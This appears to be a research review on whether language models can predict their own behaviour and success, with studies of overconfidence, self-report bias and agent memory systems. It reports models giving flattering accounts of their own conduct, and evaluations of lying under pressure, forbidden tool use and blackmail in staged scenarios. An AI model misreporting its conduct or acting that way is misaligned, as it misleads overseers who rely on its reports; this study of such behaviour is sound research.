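Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested a different kind of self-knowledge: whether a model can predict how often it behaves in a certain way. They ran nine evaluations on twelve model configurations. Six were small or mid-size models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

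Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, which tests for excessive agreement with the user, the conditions are exam subjects, such as law or physics. For each subject, the researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. They then described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would abandon its answer.

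Their main score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 means they do not track it at all. A model that gives the same answer for every condition scores 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did on sycophancy when it predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

The table gives the average correlation for four ways of predicting a model's behaviour. In the second, the model sees the actual test questions before it predicts. In the third, it sees the same questions but predicts what "capable AI agents in general" would do. The fourth uses the average measured behaviour of the other models, without consulting the model itself. The bottom row averages over every usable combination of model and evaluation.

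| Behaviour measured | Direct question | Shown the exact items | Same items, AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions such as loans | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
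| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Passing the airline customer to a person | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die in a staged scenario | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| **Average** | **+0.04** | **+0.24** | **+0.28** | **+0.53** |

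When asked directly, the models could barely predict which conditions would affect them most. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the question about AI agents in general worked just as well. It scored slightly higher (+0.28 versus +0.24), though the difference is within the margin of error. A model can therefore reach the same accuracy without making a prediction about itself.

Three other controls gave similar results. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour at +0.35, better than that model's own prediction. A model's predictions about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, at +0.25 against +0.27. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its own measured results on some conditions, it predicted its results on the rest at +0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 from the same record, so the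 model gained no advantage from having produced the record itself.

After allowing for what other models' behaviour predicts, a model that saw the exact questions still added a little information, with a correlation of +0.12. This might be self-knowledge, or the model might be picking up details in the questions that an average over other models doesn't capture. Blandfort and Pawar don't treat the result as proof of either.

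On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models. The uncertainty range is −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with scale is still possible.

### A flattering account

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted less harmful conduct for themselves than for a general AI agent. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful conduct, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. Their direct self-reports were also lower than the measured rates, by 19 points on average and by 42 points for use of a forbidden tool.

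Asking a model about itself raised the prediction on exam questions, where a high rate is good, so the shift goes in whichever direction makes the model look better. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned, although the effect is large and its margin of error is small.

This seems to conflict with the idea that models underestimate themselves because they learned from text about weaker systems. But both effects could be real, since a model could hold an outdated view of what AI agents can do in general and still rate itself somewhat higher than those agents. The study compares a model with its own idea of other agents, so it can't show whether that idea is out of date.

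### Training on its own record

A developer might try to solve the problem by measuring a model's behaviour and training the model to report it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this and ran into a problem similar to the cutoff lag. Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of a certain kind of question, and the developer trains it to say "60%". The training also changes the weights that produce its other answers, and it now says yes 75% of the time. Its self-description is wrong because it still reports the rate from before the training.

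When a developer trains a model, *M*₀, to report its own behaviour, the result is a new model, *M*₁, that reports *M*₀'s behaviour. The report is correct for *M*₁ only if the training did not change the behaviour. The developer could measure *M*₁ and train again, but that training may change the behaviour too. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, because the developer needs a model whose behaviour stays the same when it learns to describe that behaviour.

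The size of the problem depends on the model. A model's tendency to say yes is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when doing so requires answering "yes" rather than "no". Training shifted this tendency by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and by only 0.05 in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's new self-description was therefore nearly up to date, while Llama's still partly described the earlier model.

In one version of the training, the models learned to state how far they differed from a typical language model. The correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour was 0.47 before this training and 0.84 when both were measured again afterwards. But the improvement was mostly limited to the kind of question used in training, and the models showed no consistent gain in predicting their exam results or their sycophancy.

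### Do the two studies disagree?

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. The trained models hardly improved at describing their general behaviour, with Llama's correlation going from +0.18 to +0.19 and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model may be able to predict one short answer by computing it internally, whereas a rate of behaviour over many situations may not exist anywhere inside the model in a form it could use. Similarly, a person can say which word comes to mind without knowing how often they interrupt others. This would explain why self-predictions could follow a change in behaviour in the 2024 experiment, while a trained-in statement about a rate lagged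 behind.

A capability claim is about a rate, so the 2026 study is the closer guide to what an agent's "I can" or "I cannot" is worth. But eight of its nine evaluations concern conduct, such as lying or breaking rules. Only the exam questions measure ability, and they test knowledge rather than long tasks with tools. (How well models predict success on particular tasks is the subject of the next section.)

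The exam results also left little for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the reliable variation in behaviour that is specific to one model as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For exam questions the share is about 0.04, because the models mostly find the same subjects hard. For the airline evaluations it is close to 1. A model's failure to show special insight into its exam results is therefore unsurprising, and says little about whether it could have such insight where models differ more.

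Models can differ substantially in ability even though this share is small. Suppose one model scores 50, 60 and 70% in three subjects and its successor scores 70, 80 and 90%. The correlation between their scores is exactly 1, although the successor is 20 points better in every subject. The correlation reflects which subjects are harder, not the overall level. But the overall level is what changes most when a stronger model replaces a weaker one, so an agent that has learned from text about its predecessors may be right about which tasks are hardest and still badly underestimate how many it can do.

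Blandfort and Pawar think that models probably learn their general picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants. If so, that picture should be as out of date as the text. They did not test this, but a researcher could ask models with different training cutoffs how well AI agents perform on the same tasks, and check whether models with later cutoffs give higher estimates.

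## How well do models predict which tasks they can do?

An agent deciding whether to take on a task needs to estimate how likely it is to succeed at that task, and general knowledge about AI systems is a poor substitute. Researchers usually obtain this estimate by showing a model the task and asking for its chance of success. An estimate made before the attempt helps to decide whether to start. One made afterwards helps to decide whether to trust the result, and the model can then base it on its own work as well as the task. Most research on these estimates concerns the agent's own ability, but only within a single session.

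### Level and ranking

Suppose an agent looks at five tasks, states its probability of success on each, and then attempts them all.

| Task | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Success |
| B | 0.9 | Failure |
| C | 0.8 | Success |
| D | 0.7 | Failure |
| E | 0.7 | Failure |

Overconfidence is the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. Here the average is 0.8 and the success rate is 0.4, so overconfidence is 0.4. A negative value would mean that the agent underestimated its success rate.

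Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks it will solve than to those it will fail. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the model solved tasks A and C and failed B, D and E, which makes six pairs of a solved and a failed task. Task A has the same probability as B and a higher one than D and E, for 2.5 points. Task C has a lower probability than B and a higher one than D and E, for 2 points. The AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

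Suppose each success earns a dollar and each failure costs one. The agent should accept any task with a probability of success above 0.5, and it rates all five above that. It succeeds at two and fails at three, so it loses a dollar overall, even though its ranking of the tasks is well above chance. If it had accepted only the tasks it rated 0.8 or higher, it would have made a dollar.

Subtracting 0.4 from every estimate would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the estimates wouldn't change. No estimate would then be above 0.5, so the agent would have no reason to take the losing bet. But the estimates would still be badly calibrated. Task C, for example, would have an estimate of 0.4 even though every attempt in its group succeeded. Researchers therefore also use the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups of similar size, measures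 the gap between prediction and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps. Here the subtraction lowers it from 0.48 to 0.24. An agent that estimated 0.4 for every task would have an error of zero, but its estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks.

### From questions to jobs

Early work was about answering questions rather than doing tasks. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the early results as encouraging because models gave well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions, and researchers could train them to predict, before seeing the options, whether they knew an answer.

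Later findings were less favourable. Post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because this kind of training tends to reward confident replies. The probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer is also a different measurement from the number it writes when asked how sure it is, and the written numbers are mostly too high. For an agent, the written number is the relevant one because it is the one that can end up in a plan or a note.

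### Three experiments on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models on programming rather than questions. The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated its percentage chance of solving it, after a warning that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". It wrote the code in a separate request. The researchers switched off reasoning in models that had it, because a reasoning model could have worked out the solution before giving its estimate.

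Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. The stronger Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed to rank tasks better, while Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models showed no such trend. However, most of the Claude models ranked tasks less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

In the second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. The model learned the outcome of every contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in its context window. It was instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

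To build the contracts, Barkan and colleagues collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A sequence of nine contracts, each either solvable or not, has 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns, and they ran every pattern once. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted everything would break even on average, as would one that accepted nothing. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that no longer fitted.)

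The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures, declined more contracts and made much more money. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, which is the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. General ability doesn't explain which models learned, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model corrected itself completely, and on the ninth contract all of them still predicted a success rate above 50%.

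After feedback, Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became choosier about which tasks it accepted, even though it got no better at ranking them by whether it could do them. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can solve 50 of them, and it earns a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. If it accepts them all, it makes nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and can solve 35 of those, it makes 20 dollars with the same ranking.

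The ranking was probably easier here than in ordinary work, because the contracts left out every task that some models solved and others failed. A model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard for any model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly reports that the confidence of 20 models largely follows a shared sense of difficulty.

### Did the models act on their own estimates?

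Barkan and colleagues also examined whether poor decisions or poor estimates were to blame for the losses. An agent that cares only about its average profit should accept a contract when its probability of success is above 50%. A cautious agent will require more. At its threshold *p*, the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

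where *w* is the money it has made so far and *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having that amount. If the threshold is 0.8, losing a dollar matters four times as much to the agent as gaining one, because 0.8/0.2 = 4.

For each model and each value of *w*, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions, and every model was averse to risk. The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their predictions, and that the inflated predictions led to the poor results.

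This test was lenient because each model wrote its estimate and decision in the same line, which made them easy to keep consistent, and because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they then used the thresholds to explain. A model that accepts nearly every contract will fit a low threshold whatever its reasons. Risk aversion is also only one interpretation, since a model that writes "80%" but in effect treats the contract as an even bet would make the same choices. Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated estimates did, which is what one would expect if its decisions reflected the feedback better than its estimates did.

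### Confidence during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that take many steps to fix. A model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call, and again after submitting its work. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, some with reasoning switched on.

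The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but most did not. The Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Nearly all the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would fail. The Sonnet models improved at this at first but then fell below their starting point, because their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve and more slowly, but steadily, on problems they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

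Such estimates are hard to score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal estimate at step *t* as the probability that the whole run succeeds, given everything that has happened so far, and warns against pooling the estimates from all steps. If long runs are mostly the ones that fail, an agent that lowers its confidence slightly at every step could get a good pooled score without being able to tell how well its work is going. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each step separately, but their scores still depend partly on how clearly the problems divide into easy and hard ones.

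An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 cast doubt on the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model had solved all 82 and the tests had rejected every solution, its real success rate would be 16 points higher than measured and its overconfidence 16 points lower. The true effect is probably smaller, since models also give wrong solutions to such problems. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their success rates.

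The growth of overconfidence during a task does not depend on whether the tests graded solutions correctly. Each run has one final outcome, so the success rate is the same at every step, and any change in overconfidence comes from a change in the models' average estimate. The decline in the Sonnet models' ranking is less certain. If some of their "failures" were correct solutions, the models were right to become more confident about them. Rescoring the runs without the flawed problems would show whether the decline is real.

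### Before, during and after

Newer models tested on a different benchmark also appear overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro. One agent worked on each problem, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The paper calls this P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", by analogy with P(IK). The second agent could read files but not run code. For estimates made before the attempt, it saw only the problem and the existing program. For estimates made afterwards, it also saw the proposed change, and in one version it was told to look for bugs before giving a number.

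Each cell below gives overconfidence in percentage points, followed by the AUROC.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | +35; 0.62 | +77; 0.53 | +37; 0.64 |
| Three quarters of the way through | +12; 0.53 | +45; 0.64 | −10; 0.52 |
| After the attempt | +39; 0.58 | +55; 0.51 | +34; 0.55 |
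| After the attempt, looking for bugs | +26; 0.55 | +40; 0.57 | +20; 0.64 |

Gemini's estimates of success averaged 99% before the attempt, but it solved only about one problem in five. For all three models, estimates made beforehand ranked the problems slightly better than ordinary estimates made afterwards, even though the agent estimating afterwards had more information. With only 100 problems, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent reviewing it. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the work depended on a technical name it couldn't look up. After reading a neat solution, it gave an estimate of 82%, but the solution failed.

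Confidence fell during the work, and Opus 4.5 ended up underestimating itself. But confidence fell about as much on problems the agents went on to solve as on those they failed, so the drop barely helped predict which they would solve. In the earlier experiment, the Sonnet models had become more confident. The procedure may explain the difference, since Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent to read an unfinished record and look for signs of confusion.

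Looking for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, which is almost the same as subtracting a constant. A standard statistical adjustment of the original estimates reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. But the adjustment requires a record of past outcomes and can't improve the ranking. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, so looking for bugs may have found real faults, though this difference could be chance.

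Bias toward a model's own solutions doesn't explain the results either. In a smaller test with 25 problems, both models rated GPT's solutions above Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

### Forecasts of scores and of time

Models from late 2026 still overestimate how well their finished work will score. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on a hidden evaluation. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and by 40 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models were forecasting scores rather than probabilities of success, so these errors aren't directly comparable with the table above. The models predicted lower scores on the hidden evaluation than in development, but where the hidden cases differed by design from the ones provided, they predicted only 27% of the drop.

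Agents also misjudge how long their work will take. According to *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average for runs that took 85, and GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes for runs that took 17.5. Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, so Opus was less accurate on single tasks than its average suggests. *AgentTime* measures how closely forecasts follow actual times with a slope that equals 1 when the two grow in proportion. The slope was 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At 0.24, a run that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long.

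GPT-5.5's fourfold overestimate fits the guess that models learn how long tasks take from text about human work, but the study was preliminary and doesn't establish where the estimate of an hour and a half comes from.

### Other ways of asking

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to predict whether it will fail. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, with higher effort ratings indicating a greater chance of failure. On hard tasks, using the best rating for each model raised the AUROC by an average of 6.7 points for proprietary models and 8.9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best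 of several ratings after seeing the results. They also report that effort is better calibrated than confidence, but this depends on how the effort score is converted into a probability.

In the more practical test, models judged each question before answering it and could decline. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything and 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer when it could decline. The latter figure rose to 35.2% when it first thought about its confidence, and to 39.4% when it thought about the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash barely benefited, going from 52.4% to 53.0%, because it seldom declined the questions it would get wrong, even though its ratings contained useful information.

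In another approach, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every problem five times to see which ones it could solve. They then compared training on the correct choices with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for choosing correctly.

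Training of this kind can change the ability the model is learning to judge, as happened when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to report their own behaviour. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each model's ability again after training. They scored the choices between solving and delegating from 0 to 1, giving the two equal weight. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the score on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80 and left its problem-solving intact. Training it simply to output the correct label lowered the score to 0.41 and reduced its problem-solving performance by almost 87%.

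A third version of that Qwen model, trained on explanations from a stronger model, was almost perfectly calibrated overall but often misjudged individual problems. It chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were right, compared with the 81.8% it would have got right by always choosing to solve the problem. The version trained with reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues tested the method on short problems with checkable answers, not on agents doing long jobs.

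### One task and a kind of task

All these estimates are about a particular task that the model can see. A capability claim, such as "I am good at medical data", covers a whole kind of task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing such claims in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. They had four models, including GPT-4o, predict a missing column in tables of data from fields such as medicine and finance. They also described each dataset to the model and asked how well it would do. These self-ratings predicted success comparatively poorly. The spread of the model's actual predictions was a better guide, and it can be measured without knowing the right answers.

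Ren and colleagues also found that success on one column was a weak predictor of success on another column of the same table. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance. The share rose to 53% when they adjusted for how predictable each column was, so the model did have stronger and weaker subjects. Still, one success with a hospital's records is far too little evidence for an agent to conclude that it can handle hospital records in general. The models in this study are old, and nobody has repeated the study with current ones.

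### Are newer models better judges of themselves?

Newer models solve more tasks, but there is no clear sign that they generally judge their own abilities better. The best evidence of progress is the Claude models' falling overconfidence on BigCodeBench, though some of that fall may come from higher success rates rather than more modest predictions. *MIRROR* (2026), which tested 16 models from eight developers, reports systematic overconfidence that greater scale does not resolve and self-knowledge that does not update from feedback. The finding on feedback conflicts with the Sonnet models' success in the contract experiment, but Sonnet 3.5 mainly changed how often it accepted, so a test of only how it ranked tasks would also have found no learning. A constraint from outside the model did help in *MIRROR*, cutting the rate of confident failures from 60% to 14.3%.

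Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *AwarenessBench*. They tested 18 models, up to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 abilities, and more advanced models generally scored higher overall. But the overall score includes social reasoning and planning, and only two of the tests are about judging one's own answers. One measures calibration on hard exam questions. In the other, the model answers a question, then says whether it knows how to solve it, and earns a point if it says yes after a right answer or no after a wrong one. A model that answers 10% of the questions correctly and always says no would score 90%, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

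Li and colleagues also tested 36 people. The weakest of the three human groups beat the median model by 50.6% on "self-awareness" and by 18.1% on "metacognition". This doesn't show that people are better by these margins at predicting which tasks they can do, because self-awareness here includes recognising one's own writing, where people scored 100%, and metacognition includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

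Task difficulty complicates comparisons between generations of models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that always succeeds can only err by underestimating its success rate. Researchers prefer benchmarks that current models often fail, and a model that solves 22% to 35% of the problems can overestimate its success rate by far more than it can underestimate it. A stronger model could therefore look better calibrated on the same benchmark just because more of the tasks are easy for it.

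The choice of hard tasks may also explain why models overrate themselves in these tests, even though they learned about AI from text about weaker systems. That text could have more influence on their general claims about what AI can do, or on their predictions about tasks that earlier models failed but the current one can do easily.

In most of these studies, researchers had the model attempt every task, so they could see when it had underestimated itself. In the contract experiment, however, the models learned the outcomes only of contracts they accepted. This feedback could correct overconfidence, but it could not show a model that it had turned down work it could do.

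## How do memory systems store and revise what an agent knows?

In the contract experiment, models could learn from a failure because the record of it stayed in the context window. A new session has that record only if a memory store preserved it. Between an event and a later prompt, a memory system can write, consolidate, index, retrieve, revise or delete a statement about the event, and each step can lose information.

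The insurance office's note about PDFs came from a failed call. Suppose that on 12 March the document reader could not open claim-4471.pdf because the file needed a password. Most memory systems store a shorter version of such an event, which may leave out that the file needed a password.

Researchers have tested these steps almost entirely on facts about users and the contents of old chats, so the results apply only indirectly to statements about what an agent can do.

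### Writing

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores short facts instead of whole conversations. After each exchange, a language model receives the two new messages, the ten before them and a running summary of the conversation. It then lists the facts worth keeping from the two new messages.

A pair usually consists of a user's message and the assistant's reply, so a tool's error message gets into the store only if the assistant repeats it. If the agent tells the customer "I'm sorry, I couldn't open your file", the text that the fact-writing model reads doesn't mention the password.

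How plainly a user states something also affects whether an agent recalls it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, placed 1,000 preferences of invented users in chat histories. In one version, the user stated the preference outright, for example by describing their hay fever. In another, it came up in passing, such as in an email the user wanted the agent to polish. When asked directly afterwards, an agent with Mem0 recalled 97.7% of the preferences stated outright but only 30.9% of those mentioned in passing.

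Steps other than writing also contribute to that drop. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, recalled only 9.1% of the passing mentions when it had the whole history in its context window. Systems that searched the original text by similarity of meaning recalled 18% to 21%. Mem0 did better than both, so its notes brought out details that the model otherwise overlooked. A stronger model, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, recalled 49.0% from the whole history. The reason a tool call failed is also often mentioned only in passing, in an exchange about something else.

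### Consolidation

The idea that an agent should draw conclusions from its own records owes much to *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). Park and colleagues built a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the model that then powered ChatGPT. Everything a character perceived went into its memory stream, a growing list of dated sentences. Two or three times per simulated day, the system used a four-step process to add conclusions, which the paper calls reflections.

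1. The model read the character's 100 most recent records and proposed three questions about them.
2. The system retrieved records relevant to each question.
3. The model wrote conclusions and cited the records that supported each one.
4. The system added the conclusions to the stream, with pointers to the cited records.

One character's stream thus acquired the conclusion that he was dedicated to his research on gentrification, with pointers to four records. Later reflections could cite earlier ones. The pointers preserve provenance, but the system retrieves conclusions alongside ordinary observations, so a conclusion can appear in a prompt without its evidence. (How an agent comes to write conclusions that claim too much is a matter for the next section.)

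Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, measured how much consolidation can reduce accuracy. They used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions, each about a chat history of about 50 sessions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of their nine configurations.

| What the store contained | All questions | Something the assistant had said | Facts that had changed |
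|---|---|---|---|
| The original messages | 78.4% | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| The same, minus near-duplicates | 76.8% | 96.4% | 83.3% |
| Similar messages merged into summaries | 48.4% | 39.3% | 60.3% |

Removing near-duplicates made no clear difference to the overall score, while merging lowered it by 30 points. Kerestecioglu and colleagues conclude that consolidation should remove duplicates rather than summarise. That conclusion may be too strong, because they ran consolidation as a fixed algorithm without a language model, and a model that wrote the summaries might have kept more detail.

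Another test used histories of 475 sessions and limited how much text the store could keep. Searching the original messages gave correct answers 71.2% of the time. Accuracy with the reduced store was nearly as high, at 70.1%, when the limit was 200,000 tokens, but it fell to 49.2% at 50,000 tokens and 38.8% at 25,000.

Consolidation worked better on a log of 13,127 software issues. The system discarded 58% of the stored events, and its precision in keeping events that later activity referred to rose from 75.4% to 97.2%. Unlike chats, such logs contain a lot of repetition. An agent's record of its own tool calls probably resembles the log more than the chats.

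Duplicate removal is especially risky for claims about what an agent can do. "I can read PDF files" and "I cannot read PDF files" share almost all their words, so a system that detects duplicates by text similarity may discard a correction as a repeat of the mistake.

### Indexing and retrieval

Most memory systems index statements by meaning. A model converts each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then embeds the current request and looks for the stored statements with the closest embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

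Park and colleagues combined closeness with two other measures:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of simulated hours since the system last retrieved the statement. Importance is a rating that the model gives the statement when it enters the stream, from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the cosine similarity between the statement and the current situation. The system rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the stored statements becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and weights the three equally. It then puts as many of the highest-scoring statements into the prompt as will fit.

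Suppose the system last retrieved the note "I cannot read PDF files" 10 hours ago and the full story about the password 500 hours ago. Before rescaling, the first has a recency of 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.95, and the second has about 0.08. If other notes in the store range from just used to unused for 1,000 hours, rescaling barely changes these figures, and the false note about PDFs leads by about 0.88. To overtake it, the full story would need to lead by more than that in importance or relevance, each of which is scored from 0 to 1.

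Each retrieval also resets the time since a note was last used, so a false note that the agent often recalls stays prominent. The score does not depend on whether the note is true, and the importance rating does not change after it is first assigned.

Rescaling makes a note's score depend on what else is in the store. If the agent has used every note within the past day, recency scores run only from 0.89 to 1, but rescaling stretches them to the full range. Going unused for a day can then affect a note's score as much as the difference in importance between brushing one's teeth and a break-up.

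Retrieval can also return only some of the relevant memories. When asked, one character, Tom, remembered that he planned to discuss the local election at a Valentine's Day party, but he wasn't sure there was a party because the system did not retrieve the record of his hearing about it. Similarly, an agent could retrieve the failed call but not the password.

According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this score. Recency may not deserve equal weight in it. On generated chats, Kerestecioglu and colleagues found that recency was almost useless for telling substantive messages from filler, with an AUROC of 0.51, while message length reached 0.77. However, they were testing how to choose which messages to keep, not which to retrieve, and recent messages may well be more useful to a task in progress.

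Even a statement that reaches the prompt may not affect what the agent does. In a second test, Feng and colleagues gave agents tasks in which a preference should have mattered, such as planning a spring picnic for a user with a pollen allergy. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of the 16 systems, used only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. Mem0 raised the share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o-mini used from 16.3% to 54.6%, so how a fact is presented to a model seems to affect whether the model acts on it. An agent might likewise state one of its limits when asked but ignore it while working.

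### Text that stays in view

A harness can keep some text in the context window at all times, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) divides storage into tiers, an idea taken from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast but limited memory and its disk.

| Tier | Contents | In the context window? |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | How the memory works; the agent cannot change them | Always |
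| Working context | Key facts about the user, and the agent's persona; the agent can edit both | Always |
| Message queue | Recent messages and tool results, with a summary of older ones | Always |
| Recall storage | Every message | Only after a search |
| Archival storage | Longer texts that the agent chooses to save | Only after a search |

When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, the harness warns the agent to save anything important. When the window is full, the harness removes some of the messages, for example half a window's worth, and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. A detail stays in view only if it survives every rewrite. A detail with a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. The original message stays in recall storage, but the agent sees it again only if it decides to search for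 it.

Packer and colleagues tested how much this search adds. GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier chats when it had only a summary of them, and 92.5% when it could search the full text through MemGPT. This was the developers' own test, and its questions, written by a model, were about specific details that a summary tends to leave out.

The persona in the working context is a self-description that the agent can rewrite, and it appears in every prompt until the agent changes it. In their experiments, Packer and colleagues gave the agent the persona of a person in a chat and told it never to admit to being an AI, so the persona described a role and wasn't meant to be an accurate account of what the software could do.

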